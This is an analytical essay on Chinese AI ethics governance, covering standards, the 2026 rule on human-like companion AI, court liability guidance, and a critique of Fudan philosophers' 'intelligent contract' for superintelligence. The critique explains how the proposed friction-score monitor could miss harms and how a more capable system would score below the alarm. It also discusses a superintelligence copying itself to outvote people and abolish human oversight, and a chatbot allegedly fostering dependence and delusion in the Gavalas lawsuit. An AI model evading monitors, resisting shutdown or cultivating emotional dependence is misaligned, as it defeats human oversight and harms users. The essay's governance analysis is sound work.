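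In March 2023 the national group that coordinates AI standards published a guide to standardising AI ethics governance, together with SC42. It is mainly a plan for people who write standards, so it has no legal force and gives companies few direct duties. It traces ethical risks to data, algorithms, systems and human factors. It lists ten criteria: putting people first, sustainability, cooperation, privacy, fairness, sharing, security, safety, transparency and accountability. Nine of these match the topics Zeng and colleagues used to sort AI principles in 2018. The tenth is sustainability, whereas Zeng and colleagues' tenth topic was very advanced AI. The drafters probably knew that paper or a later list derived from it.

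The 2023 guide treats controllability as part of safety, alongside robustness and reliability. This makes controllability easier to test but narrows the idea. An engineer can measure how often a stop button works, but testing the software won't show whether staff have time to use it, which was the problem in the triage example.

TC260 released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reports that the government drafted it with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies. The framework divides risks into those inside the technology, those that arise when people apply it, and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. It also grades risks by where people use a system, how capable the system is and how many people it reaches. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework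 2.0* describes the framework's detailed technical recommendations for every stage of a system's life.

Human control covers more here than it did in 2021. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already listed the danger that AI might one day try to take control from people. Version 2.0 makes preventing loss of control one of its principles and calls for people to keep the final decision. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern among Chinese experts about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The stop button now has to work on both a faulty robot and a system that might resist being stopped, and a test designed for the first may be useless for the second.

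The framework is not binding either, but regulators use TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI to decide which services may launch. These call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of the questions sampled from it. In medicine, according to Xinhua, ethical guidelines from August 2026 apply the principle of human control by barring AI output from serving as a final diagnosis and leaving the final decision to the doctor.

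### Which services the human-like AI rule covers

The interim measures on human-like AI interaction services are binding. The internet regulator and four other departments published them on 10 April 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction, such as an AI girlfriend that remembers earlier conversations. They do not apply to tools for customer service, question answering, work assistance, education or research unless those tools involve continuing emotional interaction.

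The word "continuing" made the rule narrower than the December 2025 draft, which applied to emotional interaction in general and could have included a shop's chatbot that consoled a customer over a lost parcel. The boundary is still uncertain, because people can become attached to a general assistant not designed as a companion. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the definitions and propose combining a general description with a list of examples.

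### Dependence, minors and older people

In *AI拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun set out the rule's main prohibitions. A service may not encourage self-harm or suicide, or attack users' dignity. It may not flatter users excessively or lead them into dependence that damages their real relationships. It also may not manipulate their emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions, for instance about money.

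Providers must also tell users that they are talking to AI. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), also of Han Kun, write in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that providers may not aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or create addiction. This ban covers the product's design as well as its output. A company that rewards its engineers only for lengthening conversations would struggle to comply, even if each reply looked harmless.

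The rule bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18, so a companion app may not offer a 15-year-old a virtual boyfriend or mother. It may offer a 13-year-old a talking fox, but only with a guardian's consent. The company running the app must identify which users are minors and give them a special mode with time limits, risk reminders and a way to block characters.

The government encourages companionship services for older people, but the rule bars providers from using human-like features to mislead them. Providers must also display clear warnings and respond when an older user asks for help.

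If a user shows extreme distress, the service must respond with calming words and encourage them to seek help. If the user threatens suicide or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft required a human employee to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide. According to Han Kun's accounts, the final rule requires the provider to offer help and take other necessary measures, which gives the provider more discretion.

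A 45-year-old who has just lost his job and talks to the app all night gets only the general protections. Dong and Wang object to judging vulnerability by age alone and want mental state to count too. That would protect more of the people at risk, but it would also require companies to assess users' mental states from some of their most private conversations.

Most duties fall on the provider, but app stores must also check the services they distribute. A provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a human-like AI service, changes it significantly, or reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly users. It also needs separate consent before using people's conversations with the service to train a model. A family seeking compensation for harm, however, has to rely on civil law.

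### Did philosophers or reported harms lead to the rule?

Reported harms appear to be the main reason for the rule. Duan and colleagues link the ban on encouraging self-harm to tragedies involving chatbots around the world. In a commentary on the draft, Jia and Long (2026), two other Han Kun lawyers, write that media reports of extreme incidents had made the government want to regulate sooner. *我们还是理性人吗？*, a Fudan report by Xin and colleagues (2026), begins with suicides of young users in the United States and the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI. TC260 had also listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk in Framework 2.0, three months before the draft. Article 1 of the draft names only laws and regulations as its basis.

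Reported harms explain why officials acted, but not why they chose to protect relationships, since American states responded to similar cases with narrower laws. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026) compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. She argues that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide how intimate to become with it, and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and treats artificial intimacy as a matter of social relationships and values.

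A Confucian would find much of this familiar. Pak-Hang Wong judges a technology by whether it helps people fulfil their roles, and a virtual mother for a lonely child is an obvious case for that test. But people who are not Confucians could also worry about such a child, and a government concerned about falling birth rates would have its own reasons to prefer that people find human partners. The resemblance shows that a Confucian could defend the rule, but not that Confucians inspired it.

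The rule also does not reject artificial companionship. Dong and Wang point out that the State Council's 2017 AI plan called for assistants capable of emotional interaction, and that a 2025 policy encouraged companion applications. Officials wanted the industry to grow and then had to address its possible effects on users.

### When a provider is at fault

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion to guide judges in AI disputes. China has no general AI law, so the court based the opinion on the Civil Code and other existing statutes. Under Article 3, a person or company is liable only if at fault, unless a law expressly provides otherwise. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, how serious and widespread the risk was, what its developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible. For users, judges should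 consider how far the user could foresee and control the damage.

In a Hangzhou case, a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and received a wrong campus address. The chatbot insisted it was right and "promised" 100,000 yuan if it was not, according to Liang, a lawyer who analysed the case. The user sued and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains that the provider had used common industry methods to improve accuracy and had warned users about errors. But in another case, a court held a provider liable after its AI invented a criminal offence, according to *技术不是“免责牌”* (People's Court Daily, 2026).

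Article 7 covers generated content that violates someone's rights, such as those to reputation or privacy. The victim notifies the provider, with initial evidence and proof of identity, and the provider becomes liable if it does not act promptly. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, told CCTV News that providers cannot predict every prompt or examine every output in advance, but can act once they know about a problem. This approach is reasonable when a chatbot generates a false claim that a teacher is a thief, although the teacher has to discover the claim before reporting it.

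But providers cannot always wait for a complaint before acting. Members of the court's adjudication committee insisted that companies must not profit without taking responsibility. They said judges might apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, under which an online service is liable if it knew or should have known about a user's wrongdoing and did nothing. Lawyers call this the "red flag" principle. The opinion has no separate article on it, so judges will have to decide when wrongdoing is obvious enough that a provider should have known about it.

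| Situation | Who may be liable |
|---|---|
| A chatbot defames someone unprompted | The provider, if it does not act promptly after notice |
| A user tricks a chatbot into defaming someone | The user; also the provider, if it does not act promptly after notice |
| A user's wrongdoing is obvious | The user, and possibly the provider even without notice |
| A defect in a self-driving car injures someone | The producer or seller, under product liability |
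| A car with driver assistance crashes | Driver, producer and seller, according to their share of responsibility |
| Free open-source code causes harm after its authors disclosed its functions and risks | Possibly not the authors |

In copyright cases, nobody can escape liability by pointing out that AI produced the work. Judge Li Jian told China Youth Daily (2026) that liability should match each party's ability to control the outcome and its duty of care. Developers who deny infringement must produce evidence about their training data and methods, since outsiders cannot obtain it. This approach gives legal effect, at least for copyright, to the Ethical Norms' idea that humans are ultimately responsible. The Norms don't specify which human is responsible, and this approach decides that by looking at who had control. The court postponed deciding whether training on copyrighted works without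 permission is lawful.

The opinion fits companion services less well. In *规则转译*, the law professor Sun Haoliang (2026) defends applying product liability to cars and fault liability to generative AI, arguing that generative AI mainly produces information and does not directly injure people. The suicides behind the human-like AI rule cast doubt on that distinction. A notice after the event also does little when the harm developed over months of private conversation. Duan and colleagues report that a federal court in Florida allowed a product liability claim against Character.AI to proceed insofar as it concerned the app's design and not what the chatbot expressed.

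A Chinese family could still argue fault under Article 3. If the provider never built the required mode for minors, a judge would probably treat that as strong evidence of fault. If the provider built everything required and a child was still harmed, the case would be much harder, because the judge would have to decide whether following the rules was enough to avoid fault.

### Can a checklist replace judgement?

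The worry that ethics review becomes paperwork also applies to standards and detailed rules. Dong and Wang want regulation to move from formal compliance to rules that fit the risk. Duan and colleagues, who advise companies, warn them not to check a product mechanically against one rule after another, and recommend considering ethics during design.

The draft rule on human-like AI included an alert after two hours of continuous use, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). An inspector can test such an alert quickly, but a company could install it and still train its chatbot to sound hurt whenever a user says goodbye. To recognise that as a way of creating dependence, someone has to read the conversations and consider how they affect users.

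Standard-setters and their allies answer that ethics without standards changes too little. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, argued in *人工智能伦理治理研究报告* (CAICT, 2023) for measures to make ethics technical, build it into engineering and standardise it. It also wanted to match the level of control to the risk and involve several disciplines, which would leave some room for judgement. Cheng and Peng (2023), in *可信人工智能标准体系建设研究*, recommend standards for ethical concepts as well as technical ones. The historian of science Wang Yanyu (2020) argued in *人工智能风险研究* that ethical constraints and companies' self-regulation were failing to contain AI's risks, which supports the standard-setters' impatience.

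The standard-setters are right about duties that an engineer can verify. Without a written requirement, a tired team preparing for a launch may forget the stop button. Their case is weaker for harms such as dependence, because time, the easiest thing to measure, is a poor measure of them. A lonely man may benefit from three hours of conversation, while a manipulative chatbot may need only ten minutes to persuade someone to hand over their savings. The final rule sensibly combines items that inspectors can check, such as age limits, with broad bans that someone has to interpret.

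It also matters who writes the list. TC260's *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023), a white paper on AI security standards, names among its drafters the industry ministry's standards institute, four universities including Fudan and Tsinghua, and companies such as SenseTime, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba. These companies know what is technically feasible, but they also benefit from requirements they can easily meet. The white paper names only the organisations, so readers cannot tell whether Fudan sent a philosopher or a computer scientist. The court's drafting group, set up in 2025, consulted local courts, industry representatives, scholars and government departments.

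## The Fudan philosophers' answer to superintelligence and alignment

Standards committees assume that someone can list a system's risks in advance and write a test for each. A group of philosophers at Fudan University in Shanghai thinks this approach will fail for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in thinking and acting. They want people to make a contract with such a system, and they have sketched software to monitor it.

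### Three reports in fifteen months

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology at Fudan, began the project with Liu Yongmou, Yan Hongxiu and others. In *Superintelligence: A Minority Report*, released in April 2025, they argued that superintelligence was turning from fantasy into a real problem. They discussed technical and philosophical responses at length but only outlined an ethical one. A second report followed in April 2026. The main proposal in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (2026) is to move from the social contract to an "intelligent contract" between people and machines, which both sides could renegotiate.

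The third report, on artificial superintelligence (ASI), added an engineering design. In its English edition, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that the Review Measures made it more urgent to put ethics into practice. Twelve people wrote the report and released it on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026). Its nine expert advisers include Liu, Yan and Duan Weiwen, who all work on the philosophy of technology, and Fu Changzhen, a specialist in Confucian ethics. Being listed as advisers does not show that they endorse the contract.

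A companion volume discusses a Tencent Research Institute slogan, "reassure the public and empower humanity". According to the volume, reassuring the public requires that people can understand an AI system, intervene in it and trace what it did. Reviewers already examine much the same things under the Review Measures.

### Three assumptions about AI

Yang and colleagues reject three assumptions that they find in most work on AI risk:

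- AI develops continuously, from narrow systems that do one task, through general AI, to superintelligence.
- AI comes in levels, such as Google DeepMind's six levels of capability or the European Union's four classes of risk.
- AI is a tool, so its dangers come from faults and misuse.

On these assumptions, experts can identify, measure and manage a risk. Yang and colleagues' Chinese example is a framework from the safety organisation Concordia AI that sets yellow and red lines for dangerous capabilities. They accept that such methods work for ordinary AI, but argue that the risks of more advanced AI arise from continuing interaction between people and machines, so nobody can draw a clear boundary around a risk or estimate its probability.

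They argue against continuity by pointing to breaks in AI development, above all the change from a tool to an agent that acts for itself. But continuous progress can also have sudden effects, so people can expect surprises from AI and still think it develops continuously. If an AI system gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, it will complete a 100-step task without error in about 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed in about 90%. Users would notice a large change, although accuracy per step rose by less than one percentage point.

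The evidence against risk levels is also weak. Yang and colleagues point out that the European Union did not have technical standards for high-risk AI ready on time, and that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to link the start of the rules to the standards. This shows that standards take a long time to write, but not that the risk levels are wrong.

Their argument about tools is stronger, because an AI agent, unlike a hammer, may choose many of its own tasks. Western alignment researchers have made this point for years, however, including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Yang and colleagues use his report as an example of the old approach, but they also cite his separate proposal for dealing with AI agents.

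### Spherical risk and the Gavalas case

Yang and colleagues replace the old approach with ideas from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who holds that people always live inside shared spaces that shape them. Sloterdijk calls intimate pairs, such as lovers or a mother and child, "bubbles". Nations and religious communities are "globes", and modern society is "foam", in which people are connected but also isolated. Yang and colleagues argue that people and AI form new spaces of this kind. They use "spherical risk" to mean the tension and instability inside such a space, which gradually changes how a person thinks and feels.

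Their main example is the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida. His father sued Google for wrongful death and product liability in a federal court in California in March 2026, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*. According to the lawsuit, Gavalas talked to a voice version of Google's chatbot Gemini as if it were his wife, and came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. In late September 2025 he went there armed with knives to intercept a truck, which never appeared, and a few days later he killed himself.

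The complaint alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was "a fully-sentient ASI", according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*. *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide* (Jones, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Google of designing the chatbot to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency". Google replied that Gemini told Gavalas it was AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. It said it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, but conceded that AI models "are not perfect".

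Yang and colleagues retell the allegations as established facts and leave out Google's reply. They write that Gemini manipulated Gavalas and cut him off from the real world, and they conclude that his death was more than a technical malfunction or one person's psychological problem. In their view, a distorted bubble had replaced a human relationship, and the chatbot could not carry out the duties of a partner or relative.

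This describes well how harm can build up over two months of conversation without any single message that an inspector would pick out. It also fits the concern about dependence in China's rule on human-like AI. But the case does not support the larger claim that the idea of AI as a tool has failed. The father's lawsuit alleges that Google designed the product badly and left out safeguards. If he is right, Google could have changed the design.

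The case also does not show that such risks are impossible to measure. Researchers can have testers play users with delusions and count how often a chatbot goes along with them. Flattering AI "promotes dependence", according to the title of a 2026 paper in *Science* that Yang and colleagues themselves cite. A risk that develops slowly inside a relationship is harder to measure than a faulty stop button, which is a reason to design longer tests.

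### A contract between people and AI

Yang and colleagues distinguish a "negative" contract, which people make out of fear, from a "positive" one, which they make to live well together. They model the negative kind on Thomas Hobbes, who imagined people giving up some freedom to a ruler to escape violence. A party that becomes strong enough may leave such a contract. The positive kind comes from John Rawls, according to the glossary.

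Yang and colleagues also intend the contract to replace one-way alignment, in which people try to fit AI to their own values, with "co-contracting" by both sides. They warn against a Faustian bargain in which people give up their own judgement in return for AI's productivity and an imaginary escape from responsibility.

Their account of responsibility draws on the American philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who explains blame through what people owe one another. If an AI system discriminates or invades someone's privacy, the contract would entitle people to blame the machine as well as its owners, its developers and whoever put it to use. The last three should be open to blame, but blaming the machine too could do harm, because it has no money to pay damages and a company would welcome the chance to shift some of the blame onto it. Yang and colleagues also say that present AI is not a subject in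 the legal or ethical sense, so it is hard to see how it could be a party to a contract.

The contract would operate in five steps:

1. Software monitors the AI system's conversations and actions.
2. It calculates a "friction" score, which is meant to show when a situation goes beyond the existing ethical rules. Two public collections of human judgements about AI answers serve as a starting reference.
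3. If the score passes a limit, a second program looks for contradictory commands and isolates them.
4. The AI system suspends its decision, and a human committee makes a ruling.
5. Engineers add the ruling to the system as a new rule.

The third step uses four-valued logic. In ordinary logic, a statement is either true or false, and anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that accepted both "break down the door to save someone" and "do not break down the door" could in theory derive any command. Four-valued logic adds the values "both" and "neither". The program can mark the door problem as "both" and set it aside without damaging the rest of its reasoning.

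It then tries to prove that the two commands are equivalent at a more general level. If it cannot, a small language model writes a plain-language explanation for the committee, which would include philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public.

### Calculating the friction score

A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, called a token. Its prediction loss is high when the token that actually comes next had a low probability. Yang and colleagues compare the current model's loss with that of a reference model and add up the differences:

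friction = sum over all tokens of (current model's loss − reference model's loss)

The loss for a token is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave it and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the text is "Break the door down" and each word is one token. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | Current model's probability | Reference model's probability | Current loss | Reference loss | Difference |
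|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| door | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.61 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| down | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The score is 0.63. The sample code sets the limit at 0.5, so this sentence would trigger an audit.

The numbers show only that two words were less probable under the current model than under the reference model, not whether breaking down a door is right. A message full of rare chemical names or in an unfamiliar dialect could score highly without raising any moral question. A daughter who asks whether to tell her dying father the truth faces a conflict between honesty and kindness, but she may describe it in words that both models predict easily.

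The proposed monitor could have missed the Gavalas case, which Yang and colleagues use to explain why people need one. Romantic conversation is common in books and online, so two language models might predict it about equally well.

Another problem with the sum is that long conversations would set off the alarm merely because they are long. If the current model's loss is higher by only 0.001 per token on average, the score will pass 0.5 after about 500 tokens, roughly a page of text. Engineers could fix this by using an average instead, but that might hide one alarming sentence in a long chat.

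A more powerful AI system would probably also be less likely to set off the alarm. Yang and colleagues describe the reference as an ideal model, but nobody has one, so engineers would have to use a real model. A system that predicts text better than the reference has a lower loss, and its score falls below zero. A superintelligence would probably predict text better than any model its overseers had.

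Yang and colleagues base the score on "epiplexity", a measure that Marc Finzi and colleagues proposed in 2026. It measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. This may be useful for studying how models learn, but connecting it with ethics requires a separate argument. A more direct monitor would be trained on conversations in which people had marked moral conflicts or signs of dependence. It would also make mistakes, but researchers could check whether it detected those conflicts and signs.

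### The committee and the targets

Suspending a decision is sensible when there is time. A bank's AI system that cannot reconcile a customer's privacy with a fraud investigation can wait a few days. But if someone is unconscious behind a locked door, waiting for a committee is itself a choice that could kill them. People usually settle such emergencies in advance, with a rule that saving a life justifies damaging a door, and an AI system needs rules like that before it needs a new logic.

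The committee could also have too much to do. If a service handled ten million conversations a day and the monitor flagged one in 10,000, the committee would receive 1,000 cases a day. Yang and colleagues don't say who would appoint the committee's members or set the limit for the friction score, which determines which conflicts the committee sees.

Yang and colleagues plan six months of preparation, a year of regional trials and then worldwide expansion, up to three years after the start. Their targets are for the monitor to catch more than 90% of ethical conflicts and for the committee to be able to understand and decide more than 95% of the cases it receives. They report no trial in which a system reached either target.

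The 90% goal is also incomplete because it doesn't account for false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain a real conflict. A monitor that catches 91 of them exceeds the goal. But if it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 conversations, it raises 495 false alarms, and only about one in six flagged conversations contains a real conflict. The trials would check whether the number of human interventions stayed "within reasonable bounds", but Yang and colleagues give no figure for that.

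### Equal votes and the final decision

Whenever the parties revise the contract, a person who refuses enhancement and lives in an "ecological reserve" would have the same voting weight as a superintelligence. Yang and colleagues imagine that superintelligence will divide humanity into residents of these reserves, people who have merged their thinking with AI, and guardians with the authority to inspect AI systems. They call this division an inevitable extension of sociological prediction in the Chinese edition, but only possible in the English one.

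They give a practical reason. If votes were unequal, the contract would become a command from the strong to the weak. A superintelligence would have no reason to obey such a command, because people would be too weak to enforce it.

Elsewhere in the report, however, people have the "ultimate decision-making authority", and the human committee rules on every conflict that the machine cannot resolve. The two ideas can be partly reconciled if the superintelligence votes on the contract and the committee decides particular cases, much as citizens in a democracy vote on the constitution and judges apply it. But voters who can change the contract could also abolish the committee. If the superintelligence and its allies won such a vote, people would no longer have the final decision.

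Allocating votes is also a problem. A superintelligence with one vote among eight billion people would have almost no influence, so by Yang and colleagues' own reasoning it might see no point in obeying. If it could copy itself and each copy had a vote, people could soon be in the minority.

Equal votes also don't fix the weakness that Yang and colleagues find in Hobbes's contract. A strong enough party can leave a positive contract too, unless it already cares about keeping its word. Making a superintelligence care about that is an alignment problem, so the contract depends on the alignment work it was meant to replace.

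### An "Ethicist AI" and Bengio's "Scientist AI"

An "Ethicist AI" would supervise the contract. It would first map how people in different cultures judge an act. Yang and colleagues expect judgements about theft to form one cluster and judgements about abortion to form two. The system should then leave room for both views on abortion. This is a reasonable way to treat lasting disagreement, but a single cluster doesn't show that a judgement is right, since whole societies once accepted slavery.

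When legitimate values conflict, the system would look for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Yang and colleagues give the example of a medical system that might prioritize the young in 80% of cases and the old in 20%, with the young owing the old some service in return. They don't show how these percentages follow from the parties' aims. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone, as when two fishing fleets both overfish because neither gains by stopping alone.

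The Ethicist AI would also test the contract against extreme events, such as the world running out of resources. If it found a flaw, it would call all the parties back to renegotiate. The system would be closer to a secretary than a ruler, because Yang and colleagues regard its power to convene people as more important than its power to judge.

Yang and colleagues contrast the Ethicist AI with Bengio's "Scientist AI", which they consider idealised, although their glossary describes the Ethicist AI that way too. Bengio wants to build systems that explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. Such a system could also act as a guardrail by estimating how likely another AI's action is to cause harm. That would be difficult, but it would assess harm directly, whereas the friction score measures surprise. Bengio's design would also avoid the question of votes, since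 a system without goals has no interests to represent. Yang and colleagues' plan has the advantage if companies build powerful agents anyway, because people would then have to decide how to live with them.

### The physician's four stages

Yang and colleagues use a story from the *Han Feizi*, a third-century BCE classic, to add time to their theory. The physician Bian Que tells Duke Huan of Cai that he has a slight illness in his skin. The duke feels well and dismisses the warning. The illness moves to his muscles and then to his stomach and intestines, and he ignores two more warnings. When it reaches his bones, Bian Que runs away because he can do nothing more.

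Hot compresses would have cured the illness in the skin, needles in the muscles, and medicine in the stomach. Yang and colleagues match each stage with a response to AI risk:

- skin: ethical guidelines for minor risks;
- muscles: some compulsory measures as the risk grows;
- stomach and intestines: stricter institutional controls;
- bones: the law, once conduct has become illegal.

The story is a good argument for acting early, and it corrects a fault in schemes that give a system one fixed risk class. A companion app may be harmless in a user's first week and dangerous after three months of nightly conversations. But the story works against matching law to the last stage of illness. Bian Que could do nothing for an illness in the bones, so the law would arrive too late to help. Legal limits would have to come first for a risk that nobody can reverse.

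The physician also knew which stage the illness had reached. People often cannot tell this about a new technology, a difficulty described by the Collingridge dilemma. The duke was also free to ignore the physician, just as an AI company can ignore an ethics committee that only gives advice.

The four stages resemble the levels that Yang and colleagues reject, but with movement between them. Adding this movement would improve existing schemes without replacing them.

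### Ethics sorted by its effect on innovation

Yang and colleagues also classify ethical issues by their effect on innovation. They ask whether an issue disturbs society's basic order, whether engineers can solve it, and whether dealing with it improves governance.

| Effect on innovation | Examples | Recommended approach |
|---|---|---|
| Constrains it | Justice; the digital divide | Prudence |
| Fits into it | Privacy; value alignment | Engineering |
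| Promotes it | The ideal of "technology for good" | Laws and institutions |

The exercise is meant to help make China strong in science and technology. That explains why justice appears as a constraint, but it is an odd way to rank ethical questions. If hiring software unfairly rejects a woman, justice matters to her whether or not it slows innovation. European advocates of responsible innovation would ask whether the innovation is worth having, but the table has no column for that question.

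The table also places value alignment oddly, as a problem that engineers can solve and that is unlikely to cause a social crisis. Yet Yang and colleagues describe the issues in the first row as "alignment-oriented" because they involve conflicts of values that code cannot remove. The rest of their report supports this second view, since people would hardly need a contract with a superintelligence if engineers could solve value alignment by themselves.

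### Zeng Yi's co-alignment

Zeng Yi, the AI scientist who helped write the 2019 principles, also wants people and AI to adapt to each other, but he starts with what happens inside the AI system. In the 2025 paper *Redefining Superalignment*, Zeng and colleagues propose "co-alignment", which has two parts. People would supervise AI from outside and keep the final decision, with automated tools to help them find and correct faults. The AI system would also develop self-awareness, reflection and empathy, so that it could work out what people need and care about their well-being without being told to. Through repeated interaction, people and AI would move towards a shared society, in keeping with Zeng's earlier idea of symbiosis.

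The paper responds to Western work on how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI tested a small version of this problem by training a strong model on answers from a weaker one. The strong model often did better than the weaker one, but usually worse than when it was trained on correct answers. Zeng and colleagues doubt that such methods will be enough for superintelligence, since a system could obey its supervisors without caring about them.

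Their doubt is reasonable, but empathy is difficult to verify. A system may predict people's feelings accurately and use that knowledge to comfort them, sell them something or manipulate them. A gentle tone is not enough, so developers would need evidence of what the system does when kindness conflicts with its other goals.

Another risk of mutual adaptation is that people and AI may end up agreeing because the AI has persuaded people to change their values, rather than because it has learned what they value. The Gavalas complaint describes a man whose beliefs moved towards a chatbot's story. People therefore need a way to check their agreement with an AI system without relying on it, such as advice from friends or an independent body.

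Zeng's proposal is clearer than the Fudan contract about who makes the final decision, because it does not give AI an equal vote. He also argued for putting safety first in a February 2026 interview, republished as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". Slower development would give researchers time to find out whether anything like machine empathy is possible.

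### Chinese doubts about alignment and superintelligence

Yang and colleagues criticize alignment. In the Chinese edition they say that attempts to teach AI one set of values will inevitably collapse when values conflict; the English edition has the weaker "tends to collapse". This objection is fair to a developer who treats one group's preferences as everyone's, but less fair to the whole field. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind whose 2020 paper on alignment is in their reference list, argued that people should look for fair principles they can accept despite their moral disagreements.

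The Fudan design also relies on the kind of data its authors criticise. Its two reference collections, one from the American company Anthropic and one from a Peking University group, contain about 330,000 comparisons between AI answers. Developers use such comparisons to train models to give the answers people prefer. Any bias in these comparisons would enter the contract at the start.

Qiu Dejun, a philosopher at Lanzhou University who helped write the Fudan report, raises a more specific doubt. In *Formalization of Dynamic Contract Ethics for Superintelligence*, Qiu and Li Weinong (2026) examine two mathematical systems that could express such a contract, one of them homotopy type theory. They find both powerful but too rigid, because each is meant to provide a single consistent framework, while a contract that people can renegotiate has to stay open. The July design uses a "dynamic" version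 of homotopy type theory to look for agreement between conflicting rules, but Yang and colleagues do not explain how it avoids this rigidity.

The same objection applies to a Western proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI, which Bengio and others published in 2024. They want to prove mathematically that a system meets a written description of safe behaviour. A proof cannot settle disagreement about what that description should contain. The method could still be valuable for narrower requirements. Doctors who disagree about when to end treatment, for example, can all want proof that a pump will never exceed the maximum dose.

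Other Chinese scholars regard talk of superintelligence as new rhetoric or a form of entertainment. In a 2026 article, Yang accepts that they have noticed real dangers in the media's stories about it, but he thinks their view distracts from what superintelligence could mean for human existence. Exaggerated stories about a danger do not show that it is unreal. But the sceptics' warning applies to the Fudan report's three kinds of future human, for which Yang and colleagues offer little evidence. A regulator dealing with chatbots and dependence today does not need these categories.

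## How far the scholars shaped the rules

The Fudan philosophers published their engineering design four months after the Review Measures took effect. Other scholars advise officials while a rule is still a draft, and a few write parts of it. Studies of Chinese policymaking describe these scholars and what happens to their advice.

### A community that the government leads

Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Rongsheng Zhu describe the people who make China's AI ethics policy as a "community of practice". The term comes from research on learning at work and refers to people who share a task and learn from one another how to do it, as nurses on a ward do. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022), they argue that the Chinese approach grew out of the joint work of a fairly stable group of officials, academics and business people, which the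 government cultivates and leads. They study how the members learn and solve problems together, rather than looking for a single author of the policy.

This helps explain why it is so hard to credit one scholar with a principle. If a professor, an official and a company engineer settle on a phrase over three workshops, there may be no answer to whose idea it was. But the account would fit almost any text, since a strict rule could mean that officials led the group and a lenient one that officials learned from companies. The concept is therefore more useful for describing who takes part than for testing whose views prevail.

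Qiao-Franco's later work covers disagreement more fully. In *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) describe a rivalry in which the science and industry ministries usually want looser controls on AI and the internet regulator wants tighter ones. The regulator tends to gain influence from public anger and the ministries from foreign competition. In April 2025 Qiao-Franco and van Beek expected slow growth and the fear of falling behind the United States to favour the ministries. The Review Measures appeared eleven months later, led by the industry ministry, but the internet regulator published its rule on human-like AI within weeks.

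In 2021, MERICS compared official principles, company codes and academic publications since 2017. Most of the academic work proposed concepts and general frameworks, and little of it critically examined particular uses of AI. Scholars seemed to be gaining influence through committees, but MERICS left open whether they could raise standards. One reason for doubt was that a scholar could get a principle adopted without changing what anyone built. Companies that signed ethics pledges also made money selling facial recognition to the police, and the government was often a major customer as well as the regulator.

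Ordinary citizens sometimes had more effect than scholars. In 2019 a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for making people scan their faces to get in, and won. Lawmakers then paid more attention to facial recognition, and MERICS thinks this was connected to the case.

### Working backwards from a rule

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, starts with a finished regulation, breaks it into terms and requirements, and traces each one back to its origin. He sorts these origins into four layers: events in the world; the priorities of Xi Jinping and the Party; debate among scholars, journalists and companies; and bargaining within the bureaucracy. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) draws mainly on Chinese documents and state media, along with conversations with people who had advised the drafters.

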